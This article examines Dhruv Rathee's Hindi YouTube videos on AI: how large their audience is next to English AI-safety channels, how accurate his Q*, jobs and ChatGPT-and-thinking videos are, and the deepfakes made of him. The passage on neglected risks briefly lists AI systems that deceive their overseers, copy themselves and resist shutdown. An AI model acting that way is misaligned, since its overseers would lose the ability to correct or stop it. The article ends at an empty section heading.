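# Dhruv Rathee and public understanding of AI risk among Hindi speakers

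## Who watches Dhruv Rathee, and how the audience compares with that of English-language AI commentators

Dhruv Rathee (born 8 October 1994) is an Indian YouTuber best known for Hindi videos on politics and current affairs. Since 2023 he has also made videos about artificial intelligence (AI) and its possible harms. These range from lost jobs to loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Much of the public argument about loss of control takes place in English. Hindi has several hundred million speakers, so a Hindi channel as large as Rathee's may be where many people first hear of the problem.

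Rathee comes from Rohtak, in the northern Indian state of Haryana. He took a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a master's in renewable energy at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and still lives in Germany. His channel started with travel clips, the first of which showed a visit to a German water park and had no script or dialogue. By the mid-2010s he had turned to explainer videos, scripted films in which one presenter explains a subject to a general audience. They now usually run 15 to 30 minutes.

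Rathee's videos are all in Hindi, which sets them apart from those of Rathee's English-speaking peers, according to *The People's YouTuber*, a profile in The Swaddle from the 2024 general election. Rathee told the magazine that the goal was to reach every Hindi speaker. The Hindi contains a good deal of English. For example, *Video #746*, Rathee's list of sources for a December 2025 video, uses English words such as "study", "participants" and "brain activity" in Hindi sentences. Many urban Indians talk this way, but it may make the videos harder to follow for someone who knows no English. In April 2024 Rathee announced five more channels, with videos dubbed into Tamil, Telugu, Bengali, Marathi and Kannada.

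Rathee's main channel had 20 million subscribers at the time of the Swaddle profile, and he said five million of them had joined in the previous two months. It had more than 29.5 million in August 2025, according to Outlook Business's report on his launch of AI Fiesta, a subscription to several companies' AI models. By late October 2026, it had 33.3 million subscribers and 6.5 billion views across 803 videos, according to *Dhruv Rathee YouTube channel analysis* by OutlierKit, a company that sells YouTube statistics. All his channels together had 42.3 million subscribers and 9.75 billion views that month, though the subscriber total counts people once for each channel they follow.

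### Why a general audience might matter

People who subscribe to a channel about AI safety have usually decided already that the subject is worth their time. Rathee's subscribers came for videos on elections, the Second World War or the Bermuda Triangle, and some of them then watch one on AI because it is his next video. They hear the argument in their own language from someone they already trust on other subjects. This is the strongest argument for Rathee's importance to public understanding of AI risk, and it holds even if his videos are no better than the English ones, as long as many of his viewers would otherwise have heard little or nothing about the subject.

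Some evidence supports the part about trust. A 25-year-old business school graduate told The Swaddle that Rathee's videos had been an entry point into politics on an apolitical campus and worked as a beginner's guide to send to friends. Sandhya Ramesh, a science journalist, described Rathee as a bridge between media houses and the public, and thought a recent video on climate change could improve media literacy on the topic. These are the impressions of a few people, most of them well educated, and they concern politics and climate rather than AI.

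The makeup of Rathee's audience is much less certain than its size. YouTube shows a channel's audience breakdown only to its owner, so outside companies have to guess. OutlierKit estimates that 89% of the audience is in India, 75% is male and 80% is between 18 and 34. It infers this from titles, descriptions and the other channels viewers watch. CreatorDB's *Dhruv Rathee* (2026), a profile from a rival data company, puts over half of the audience in the United States, but elsewhere on the same page describes it as concentrated in Germany. An Indian majority is far more plausible for a channel that covers Indian politics in Hindi, but neither company's percentages are very reliable. They cannot show how many viewers lack the English to follow AI news elsewhere.

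### How many people watched the AI videos

Three of Rathee's videos are most relevant here. In the first, from July 2023, he asks, among other things, whether AI threatens jobs and human existence. The second, from December 2023, covers Q* (Q-Star), the reported name of a research project at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the third, from December 2025, he asks whether tools like ChatGPT weaken people's thinking, which relates only loosely to AI risk. By March 2025, he had also published videos on the Chinese model DeepSeek and on AI fact-checking.

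In June 2025, YouTube listed 12,716,818 views and 520,311 likes for Rathee's July 2023 video, *The Truth about Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT*. The best figures for the other two videos come from *@dhruvrathee Dhruv Rathee*, a page on the social media tracking site LunarCrush. These figures are for "engagements", a combined total of interactions with a post, rather than views.

| Video | Published | Count | What the number is |
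|---|---|---|---|
| The Truth about Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT | 16 July 2023 | 12.7 million | YouTube views, June 2025 |
| The same video | 16 July 2023 | 13.7 million | LunarCrush engagements, about February 2026 |
| Mystery of Q-Star | 1 December 2023 | 7.9 million | LunarCrush engagements, about February 2026 |
| The DARK Side of ChatGPT | 14 December 2025 | 5 million | LunarCrush engagements, about February 2026 |

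The one video with both figures has slightly more engagements than views, as one would expect if the engagements figure consists mostly of views, with likes and comments added. If the same holds for the other two videos, they probably had a little under 7.9 million and 5 million views. The last of them had been up for only about two months.

These numbers are enormous for videos about AI but ordinary for Rathee. OutlierKit puts the channel's lifetime average at 8 million views per video, and its figures imply that a typical recent upload gets about 12 million. LunarCrush counted 22.1 and 25 million engagements for two videos on the Second World War and 28.5 million for one on the Bermuda Triangle. The Q-Star video got fewer than a video about nuclear submarines from eleven days earlier (10.3 million) and one about Japanese tsunamis from the following month (12.3 million). The LunarCrush page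 lists popular posts and omits unpopular ones, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, people seem to watch these videos because Rathee made them, not because they are about AI.

### The English-language channels

The obvious English counterpart is "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", a 2025 video from the YouTube channel AI in Context. The channel is run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling pressing global problems. The video dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development escapes human control within a few years. Its makers expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later reported that it had passed 10 million.

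The most successful English video of this kind and Rathee's most successful AI video drew audiences of about the same size, and roughly 4% of viewers liked each one. Rathee's audience no longer dwarfs that of English-language AI safety, at least for the best single videos.

AI in Context's viewers are more likely than Rathee's to go on to another video about AI. "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" brought the channel about 197,000 new subscribers, and its later videos are also about AI. The second, on the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", passed 3 million views. The third sets out a full argument that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. Someone who stays with the channel therefore hears the case for concern several times and from different angles. Rathee uploads about ten videos a month, and only a handful of his roughly 800 videos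 are known to be about AI. A viewer who found his Q-Star video alarming would next have been offered something on another subject. General channels are better at introducing people to a topic, and specialist channels at taking them further into it.

### Views, minutes and "quality"

Views are a crude measure, because a person who leaves after thirty seconds can count the same as one who stays to the end. The most careful public attempt at a better measure is *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025), which was written to show donors which English-language channels achieve the most per dollar. It does not rate Rathee's channel, but its method is easy to apply.

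It begins with the number of views and multiplies by the length of the video and by the share of it that the average viewer watches. Where creators had not supplied their own data, Abramovitch and Austin assumed 33%. The result is viewer-minutes. They then multiply by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and someone with more influence or resources, or at a turning point in a career, scores higher. Qf is fidelity, or how well the video conveys an important message. The average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing English-language AI safety YouTuber, is set at 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants people to hear. They then divide by the cost of the videos, including the value of unpaid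 time, minus any revenue. Good channels scored 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

How Rathee's audience compares with those of English-language commentators depends heavily on the measure. If his July 2023 video is about 22 minutes long, like his typical recent uploads, and people watched 33% of it, its 12.7 million views make about 93 million viewer-minutes. "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" had 84 million minutes (1.4 million hours) of watch time in December 2025. Abramovitch and Austin estimate that Miles's entire channel had roughly 32 million after about ten years. On these rough figures, one Rathee video has about three times the watch time of everything by Miles, the person whom people in the field name first.

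Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which raises his 32 million minutes to about 380 million. If Rathee's viewers count as average members of humanity (a weight of 1) and his video is as clear and accurate as one of Miles's, his total stays at 93 million. With a fidelity of one half, closer to what most of the rated channels received, it falls to about 47 million. The weights alone move Miles from a third of Rathee's total to between four and eight times as much.

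There is some evidence behind the 12. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. These answers are evidence that he influenced future researchers, most of whom were presumably comfortable in English. They are little help in judging how valuable it is for a shopkeeper in Kanpur to learn that some computer scientists fear losing control of AI. Weights like these make sense if the goal is more researchers, but if the goal is public understanding, there is good reason to count every viewer equally, which keeps Rathee ahead. The formula also has no separate term for whether a viewer would have come across the idea anyway, and the case for Rathee is strongest on that point.

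Readers disputed other parts of the study, and their changes moved the rankings a lot. Michael Dickens argued in a comment that the hundredth minute matters far less to a viewer than the first. Michaël Trazzi's short TikTok clips ranked first by views per dollar, with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36 and Miles with 7. When Dickens combined views and minutes in a geometric mean, AI in Context took first place and the clips dropped to fifth. Trazzi objected that the study had understated the clips' watch time by a factor of ten and overstated their cost. With his numbers, the clips' score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the cost figure, arguing that unpaid weeks are still a cost.

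In the disagreement about length, Jeff Kaufman preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching an hour, although the hour would add up to more total viewing time. Abramovitch was unsure, but would have chosen the hour if five or six million people watched it.

The last step, dividing by cost, is the least useful for Rathee. Abramovitch and Austin admit that it works poorly even for Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast whose sponsors cover much of its budget. A channel that earns more than it spends has no net cost to divide by, and donors did not pay for Rathee's audience, so it makes no sense to calculate how many minutes each donated dollar bought.

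### Other ways to hear about AI in Hindi

Hindi speakers also encounter these ideas through sources other than Rathee. Acharya Prashant, an Indian spiritual teacher and author, has a video that explains the progression from today's narrow AI to superintelligence, a system able to do what all of humanity together cannot. It then describes the "technological singularity", the point at which AI rewrites and improves its own algorithms and its growth becomes uncontrollable. This is closer to the central argument about loss of control than anything in Rathee's December 2025 video. Hindi news outlets also cover AI. Aaj Tak (2025) reported in June on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of ChatGPT and thinking, about six months before Rathee built a video around it.

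Dubbing may matter more than either. According to Google's *2025’s biggest trends on YouTube that gave India a new shared vernacular*, 77% of Gen Z in India had watched content or creators translated from another language. The American YouTuber MrBeast, whose videos have seven audio tracks, gained more than 47 million subscribers from India. If English-language AI channels also dubbed their videos, the language barrier, which is much of the case for Rathee, would shrink. They would still lack his standing with viewers who came to him for topics other than AI.

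### Reach is not influence

Every number so far measures reach, meaning how many people saw a video or how long they watched. Influence is a change the video caused in what viewers know, believe or do. YouTube supplies no data on influence, as Percy pointed out in the discussion of the cost-effectiveness study, and a more accurate title for the study would have asked about the cost per view. Even with full access to its channel's statistics, 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they act differently afterwards. It guesses that an hour of video is worth somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

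A video with a small audience can prompt more political action than one with a much larger audience. In May 2025 a small English-language channel, Siliconversations, made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It had at most 80,000 views and produced more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every forty views. A polished animated video that promoted the same emailing tool had 1.4 million views and apparently produced many fewer emails.

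To measure how Rathee's videos affect viewers, researchers would have to ask Hindi speakers about AI before and after they watched one, and ask similar people who had not watched. The interviews would need to be in Hindi, because a panel of English-speaking internet users would miss the people on whom the case for Rathee depends. A rise in worry during the month the Q-Star video came out would be weak evidence of the video's effect, because OpenAI's leadership crisis was already world news and other coverage could have caused the rise.

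Any such study would also have to record its respondents' politics, because Rathee is a prominent critic of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government. Police detained Rathee on 10 October 2026, the day of a planned protest in Delhi, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Dhruv Rathee?* (2026). Admirers quoted in The Swaddle trust Rathee partly for standing up to those in power. Hartosh Singh Bal, executive editor of the magazine The Caravan, called Rathee's work "fact-based propaganda in one direction". A viewer who agrees with Bal may well discount the warnings about AI too.

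## What the videos say about AI and jobs, and whether they exaggerate

Rathee's three main AI videos cover different worries. One is about lost jobs and extinction, one is about Q*, and one is about the effect of chatbots on thinking. No transcripts seem to be public, so the best guides to the videos' content are their titles and descriptions. These include his questions and some of his claims, but not the advice he offers at the end.

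### Jobs and human existence

In the description of "The Truth about Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT", Rathee calls AI a practical tool rather than a buzzword. He asks whether it will supersede human capabilities, whether it threatens humanity's existence, and how many jobs it might displace. He says the video will answer these questions, but the description doesn't include the answers.

None of these questions was outlandish in July 2023. Less than two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A video that covered only jobs would have left out a risk that concerned many of the field's leaders.

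Two years later, Rathee gave his clearest public answer on jobs, telling Outlook Business that AI is "not here to replace us" but will change the whole job market. So far, the employment figures mostly support this. Hindustan Times' *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (2026) reports positive early effects on employment and no sign yet that AI is making large numbers of people unemployable.

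The outlook is worse for young Indians. Educated young people already face a shortage of middle-skill jobs, and many of the new jobs are in low-productivity farming or informal services, according to ICPP's *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026), an op-ed from a policy centre at Ashoka University. AI threatens the cognitive work that these graduates hoped to get. A white paper on entry-level work from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, covered by Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI Impact On Jobs* (2026), found that AI could automate routine tasks and change what junior employees do, even where their roles survive. The sectors it discusses include IT, outsourced business services and finance, where many Indian graduates start their careers.

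Most of Rathee's audience is probably under 35, and for much of it "Will AI take our jobs?" is a poor question. A company can keep every existing employee and still hire fewer beginners, or expect beginners to arrive with skills they used to learn at work. "AI will not replace us" may be true of existing employees but little help to people starting their careers.

Some people inside AI companies now expect something far worse. Gupta (2026), in *'All humans will become unemployable'*, reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, thinks broadly superhuman AI could arrive in about 15 months and leave humans permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. This is one researcher's forecast, and current employment data neither support it nor rule it out, since they describe the effects of weaker systems. But it suggests that if Rathee is wrong about jobs, he may well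 be too reassuring.

### The Q* video

"Mystery of Q-Star" is the best test of whether Rathee exaggerates, because it makes definite claims about events that later became much clearer. It came out on 1 December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and about ten days after the company agreed to take him back. The title also calls Q* "The AI which threatens Humanity". Rathee writes in the description, which LunarCrush reproduces in part, that the controversial Q* "triggered" the ousting and return of Altman and of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

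The claim that Q* was dangerous and the claim that it set off the crisis both go back largely to a Reuters story of 22 November 2023. Two unnamed people told Reuters that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board to say that a discovery could threaten humanity. Some people at the company thought Q* might be a breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

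Q* could reportedly solve certain mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. This modest result excited researchers because language models of the time were unreliable at mathematics, where usually only one answer is right, and a system that could reason its way to that answer might later do the same in science. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Its sources also described the letter as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances, which is a much weaker claim than calling it the trigger.

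Others had already disputed even the weaker version. Also on 22 November, The Verge cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, had written on 20 November that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Rathee may well have covered all this in the video, but his 1 December title went much further than a careful one, which would have said that some researchers had reportedly warned about Q*.

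Later evidence weakens the claim about the trigger. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI stood to benefit from that finding, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, gave a broadly compatible account in a podcast that May. She said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said he had misinformed directors about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of the dispute, but she did not describe a frightening new machine.

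The claim about danger looks stranger in hindsight. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September 2024 the company released the first model from that work, o1. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for OpenAI's previous leading model. Other companies soon built reasoning models too. Rathee returned to the subject in early 2025 with his video on DeepSeek, which he compared with o1.

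The title was wrong about December 2023, when the system Reuters described could do school mathematics and threatened nobody. But it was a better guess about which line of research would matter than many sceptics made at the time. That was partly luck, because nobody outside OpenAI had enough evidence to know.

### ChatGPT and thinking

By December 2025 Rathee's focus had shifted from the fate of humanity to the habits of individual users. In the description of "The DARK Side of ChatGPT", he asks whether tools like ChatGPT and Google Maps are "quietly rewiring our brains", and whether AI is making people mentally lazy or just changing how they think. He mentions memory loss and a decline in critical thinking, promises global research and examples from daily life in India, and says "this isnt anti-AI panic".

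The research includes the MIT study that Hindi news outlets had covered that summer, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recruited 54 people aged 18 to 39 from universities in the Boston area and split them into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with no help. Each person wrote three essays over several months and had 20 minutes for each, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (an EEG).

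Connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different parts of the brain is linked, was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the unaided group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants returned, and those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it while those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than people who had been writing unaided all along.

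People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in, which explains the striking quotation result. The poorer recall is a real drawback for a student who is supposed to learn from the essay, but it isn't the memory loss a viewer might fear. Lower brain activity is also expected during an easier task, and it doesn't show that the brain has become worse at the harder one.

The fourth session was meant to address this, but it is the weakest part of the study. Only nine people swapped in each direction. Those who gave up ChatGPT were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the people they were compared with had practised three times, so practice alone could explain the difference. Kosmyna and colleagues pointed out that they had tested one tool, one task and a small group from one area, and asked journalists not to write of "brain rot", "harm" or "damage".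 "Rewiring our brains" is close to the language they wanted to avoid, although Rathee phrases it as a question.

Better evidence for the general worry comes from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version of the chatbot gave hints instead of answers. Its users did much better in practice and about as well in the exam as students without a chatbot.

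This trial measured what people could do afterwards, which the EEG recordings did not. It also found that the harm depended on how the tool worked, which is more useful to know than "AI makes you lazy". The evidence for adults is thinner. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and confidence may not have caused the difference.

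For Google Maps, the most relevant study is probably *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot. They tested 50 drivers and found that those who used GPS more had worse spatial memory when navigating without it. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, but those who had used GPS most since the first test showed the largest decline in spatial memory.

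On the whole, the research supports the December 2025 video's question much better than its title. There is decent evidence that people learn less when a machine does the work for them, but very little that ChatGPT permanently changes anyone's brain.

### The charge of sensationalism

Much of the criticism of Rathee is about politics. For instance, according to Cliffipedia's copy of his Wikipedia article, his coverage of a 2018 dispute between two Indian parties, the BJP and the AAP, was considered one-sided, and the Indian government blocked a 2022 video about Pakistan's political crisis. Such complaints may affect how much people trust him, but they don't bear on whether he described Q* or the MIT study correctly.

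One general criticism of explainer channels does apply to Rathee's AI videos. In *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, someone who has worked in software since the 1980s accuses popular educational channels of doing public relations for the AI industry, naming SciShow, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill, though not Rathee. In this critic's view, such channels present AI as an inevitable, godlike force that will save or destroy humanity, which advertises AI's power even when it frightens people. The critic argues that the reality is bugs and hype, and that human greed will do more damage than any runaway machine.

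The charge is fairly serious in Rathee's case. "The AI which threatens Humanity" presented an anonymous, disputed report about Q* as fact. It also placed the danger in one secret machine, whereas researchers who worry about loss of control are mostly worried about a general problem with how companies train AI systems. A viewer who believed the title would have expected Q* to do something terrible. When it was released as a paid feature of ChatGPT and nothing terrible happened, that viewer had a reason to ignore the next warning, which might be better founded.

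Rathee's defenders could reply that nearly all of his titles sound like this. LunarCrush's list of his videos includes "How Cold Drinks are POISONING Your Body", "Mobile Phone Addiction is DESTROYING Gen Z" and "The DARK Reality of Alcoholic Drinks". Sometimes the content is calmer than the title. In a January 2025 video, Rathee asked whether a virus in China would lead to another lockdown, but he explained in the description that the virus was not new, usually caused mild illness and called for ordinary precautions. Regular viewers presumably learn to read the titles as advertising.

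But if soft drinks, alcohol and ChatGPT all have a "dark" side, viewers can't tell from the word which of them is most dangerous. This should trouble people who take human extinction from AI seriously more than people who don't, because the house style makes an enormous risk look ordinary.

A stronger reply is that experts now sound as alarming as Rathee's titles. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction.

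Many people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. Critics make the same complaint about YouTubers. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, an essay for the Indian outlet Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the company heads who want to slow AI down may be self-serving, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. That seems right, because someone can profit from a warning and still be correct. Coxon was also leaving the company when he gave his warning.

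Still, the experts' warnings justify the question Rathee asked in July 2023, but not the claim he made that December. Hubinger gave a probability, a time span and a reason, whereas a title that calls one particular system a threat to humanity gives none of these. The experts' numbers are also hard to put into everyday language. Axios points out that a researcher may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, but that almost nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of disaster. An explainer in Hindi has to convey both how large the number is and how unsure the experts are, and a title is too short to convey either.

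### Sources and corrections

Rathee does more than many YouTubers to let viewers check his work. He publishes source lists for some videos, including the one on DeepSeek, and the descriptions of several recent videos link to a page on his website where he promises to list any factual mistakes.

The lists are detailed enough to be useful, and they also make Rathee's slips easy to find. *Video #692 Resources*, his list for the DeepSeek video, sets out statements from the script one by one, each with a source, a date and a link. It dates DeepSeek's research paper to January 2022, three years too early. It also places Altman's "reply", that it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models, a few lines after the launch of DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. Altman said this in June 2023. The list gives that date correctly and contains only the statements that needed a source,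 so Rathee may have explained the context in between.

The Q* video is an obvious candidate for an entry on Rathee's corrections page. LunarCrush's copy of the video's description, from about February 2026, still says that the project triggered Altman's firing, nearly two years after the WilmerHale summary. The full description of the July 2023 video doesn't link to the corrections page, and the links that LunarCrush shows are mostly under short videos on current events.

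### Risks that get little attention

Omissions are harder for viewers to notice than false claims. The dangers that worry researchers most include people using AI to design biological weapons or to attack power grids and other infrastructure. They also include AI systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist being shut down, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. The titles and opening lines of Rathee's three descriptions don't point to any of these. In 2023 he raised the possibility of extinction, but viewers would also need to know how it might happen to judge whether it is plausible or what a government could do about it.

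Between 2023 and 2025, Rathee went from asking whether AI would end humanity to asking whether it makes people lazy. The later question is easier to test and closer to his viewers' lives, and he handled it more carefully. But over the same period, AI systems became far more capable, and some of the people building them became more frightened. Someone who followed the subject only through these three videos could reasonably have concluded that the bigger danger had passed.

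## Deepfakes: Rathee as commentator, target and user of AI imagery

Indians are far more likely to have come across a deepfake than an AI system that resists being shut down. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *How pro-BJP accounts are using AI videos of Dhruv Rathee* (Adhikari, 2026), an investigation for the Indian fact-checking site NewsMeter, cites a 2024 survey by the security company McAfee. Nearly 75% of Indian respondents said they had seen deepfakes, and one in four said they had seen a political one that they only later realised was fake. McAfee sells protection against online fraud, so it has an interest in reporting high figures, but the survey also leaves out deepfakes that respondents still believe are real.

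Rathee has accused other YouTubers of spreading faked images, and supporters of the government he criticises have spread fakes of him. He also filled one of his own videos with AI-generated images and deleted the video a day later.

### What Rathee has said about faked images

Rathee doesn't seem to have made a video or short devoted to deepfakes, although many of his viewers follow him for politics and could benefit from one. His video on AI fact-checking may touch on the subject. His clearest known statement about a faked image is an angry post from October 2026.

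On 17 October Rathee held a protest outside Parliament Square in London opposing the Indian government and supporting youth protests in India. By the next day he had accused the YouTubers Abhi and Niyu of spreading fake news about the protesters. *Dhruv Rathee Hits Back At Youtuber Duo Abhi And Niyu* (Ameesha S, 2026) quotes him calling them the "Charanvandana couple", after a word for bowing at someone's feet. "Do you get orders from BJP directly to defame Indian citizens like this?" he asked, referring to Modi's party.

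One of the disputed pictures showed Saddamhusen, a man of Indian origin who lives in Britain, holding a Pakistani flag. Someone had allegedly used AI to add the flag to an ordinary photograph of him. The headline links this picture to Abhi and Niyu, but Ameesha S doesn't identify who altered it or explain how anyone knows that they used AI. Rathee offered no evidence for his suggestion about BJP orders, and he didn't show his followers how to check a picture for themselves.

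Another rumour about the same protest used a genuine clip with a false caption. On 18 October people on X shared 46 seconds of footage of Pakistani and Bangladeshi flags, supposedly filmed at Rathee's event, and it got about 52,000 views. According to Geo News' *Fact-check* (2026), the footage came from a gathering on 15 August at which the singer Amir Hashmi celebrated the independence of both India and Pakistan. Hashmi confirmed the date. A warning about AI would not have helped, and deepfake detectors would have found nothing wrong with the clip because they look for signs of AI. Like the altered photograph, the clip supported the accusation that Modi's critics are friends of Pakistan.

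### The fake phone call

Fakes of Rathee go back at least to the 2024 general election. In May that year, Swati Maliwal, a member of parliament for the AAP, accused an aide to Arvind Kejriwal, then the party's chief minister of Delhi, of assaulting her. The aide denied it. On 22 May, Rathee published a video questioning her complaint.

A recording of a supposed phone call between Maliwal and Rathee then went viral. In it, Maliwal asks Rathee not to defend Kejriwal, and Rathee says that he gets paid directly from the UK, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Tech Used to Create This Call*. An earlier Logically Facts fact-check, *‘AI-generated, fake’* (Adhikari, 2024), reports that Maliwal said she had tried to reach Rathee and he had not answered, so by her account no such conversation took place. The voices were close to the real ones but slightly robotic, with no natural pauses between sentences,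 and at one point Rathee's voice oddly repeated the name "Arvind".

Detection software mostly flagged the call as fake. TrueMedia's detector rated it "highly suspicious" overall, though it scored the call at 100% on one measure and 9% on another. Much better evidence came from ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice tools. The company told fact-checkers that it had found the user who made the recording with its software and had banned the account. A company's records are more reliable than a detector's guess, but they help only when the person making the fake uses a company that keeps them and is willing to check.

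Rebelo (2024) reported in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* that the call was one of at least three voice clones that spread in the days before Delhi voted. The other two imitated Hindi news anchors and showed an AAP candidate ahead in invented opinion polls, so the fakes didn't all favour one side.

### The AI clones

By April 2026 Rathee's imitators had moved from audio to video. Adhikari found AI clips on X and Instagram in which Rathee, a critic of both Modi and the BJP, appears to praise them. In one he says the government averted a shortage of cooking gas. In another he credits it with transforming the railways and attacks the previous government. In a third he argues for "double-engine government", the BJP's slogan for having the same party in power nationally and in a state, and cites West Bengal as an example of what goes wrong without it.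 One self-described Modi fan account on Instagram posted seven such clips. The AI clips got more engagement than the real footage on the same accounts.

These were AI clones, synthetic presenters with a real person's face and voice, generated without footage of an actual speech. The maker of a typical political deepfake takes a genuine speech, replaces the audio and perhaps adjusts the mouth. Fact-checkers can then search for the original and play the two side by side, which is the most convincing way to show an ordinary viewer that a clip is fake. Adhikari compared the clips with existing footage of Rathee and found no original, so fact-checkers could not use this method.

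That left the flaws in the clips themselves. The teeth were too wide and too bright, the hands moved stiffly and the fingers changed shape. The voice resembled Rathee's but paused in strange places and mispronounced words. Hive's detector gave every clip a probability above 90% of being AI-generated. Adhikari also asked Google's Gemini, which suggested commercial avatar services such as Synthesia or HeyGen as the likely source, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of which program made a video. Teaching people to rely on flaws like the teeth and fingers is a poor strategy, since newer video models produce fewer of them.

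The clips copied the form of an explainer video as well as the presenter. Rathee's double introduces a topic while screenshots of news reports and tweets appear as proof. Some of the reports may have been genuine. Most of what the clone says is opinion, and a fact-checker can't refute praise for the railways as they can an invented statistic. The clips deceive viewers about who is giving the praise, and the deception is valuable because Rathee is such a well-known critic. A few clips make checkable claims. In one examined by The Quint, the clone said that the BJP government in West Bengal had finished a Kolkata metro line in 120 hours, when work had only started.

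Adhikari saw signs of a coordinated campaign because different accounts posted clips that seemed to come from the same AI model. That is possible, but fans copying each other's posts would produce the same pattern, and two of the accounts had identical feeds. The investigation does not show that the BJP commissioned the clips.

### Fake channels for Hindi journalists

Rathee's case is part of a much larger problem in Hindi news. Kumar (2025), in *Indian Journalists Sound Alarm Over Their AI Clones On YouTube*, found more than 40 channels that imitated popular Hindi journalists, including Ravish Kumar, Abhisar Sharma and Rajat Sharma. Rathee is not among the people named. These channels laid AI voices over real video of the journalists, which differs from the method used in Rathee's case.

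The channels seem to have been run mainly for money. They earned advertising revenue, and some charged for members-only content. One channel, with 2.15 million subscribers, used the voice of the news anchor Sudhir Chaudhary to announce gold prices far from the market rate. Another used Rajat Sharma's name for a false report that Afghanistan had handed its Bagram airbase to India. Abhisar Sharma said that people came to his real channel to abuse him for things said in the fakes, and that some believed he ran the fake channel himself.

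YouTube suspended 21 channels after BOOM, the fact-checking organisation that published the investigation, reported them. BOOM then found another 22. Ravish Kumar and Abhisar Sharma said that new channels kept replacing the old ones. In October 2025 YouTube had launched a tool that finds AI versions of a creator's likeness and lets the creator request removal, but some of the journalists did not yet have access to it. Thyagarajan reported in *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes* that the court later permanently barred a group of channels and individuals from circulating deepfakes of Rajat Sharma. Neither remedy would do much about the clips of Rathee that NewsMeter found, because YouTube's tool doesn't cover X or Instagram and a court order against named defendants does little to stop new anonymous fan pages.

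### The withdrawn video on Sikh history

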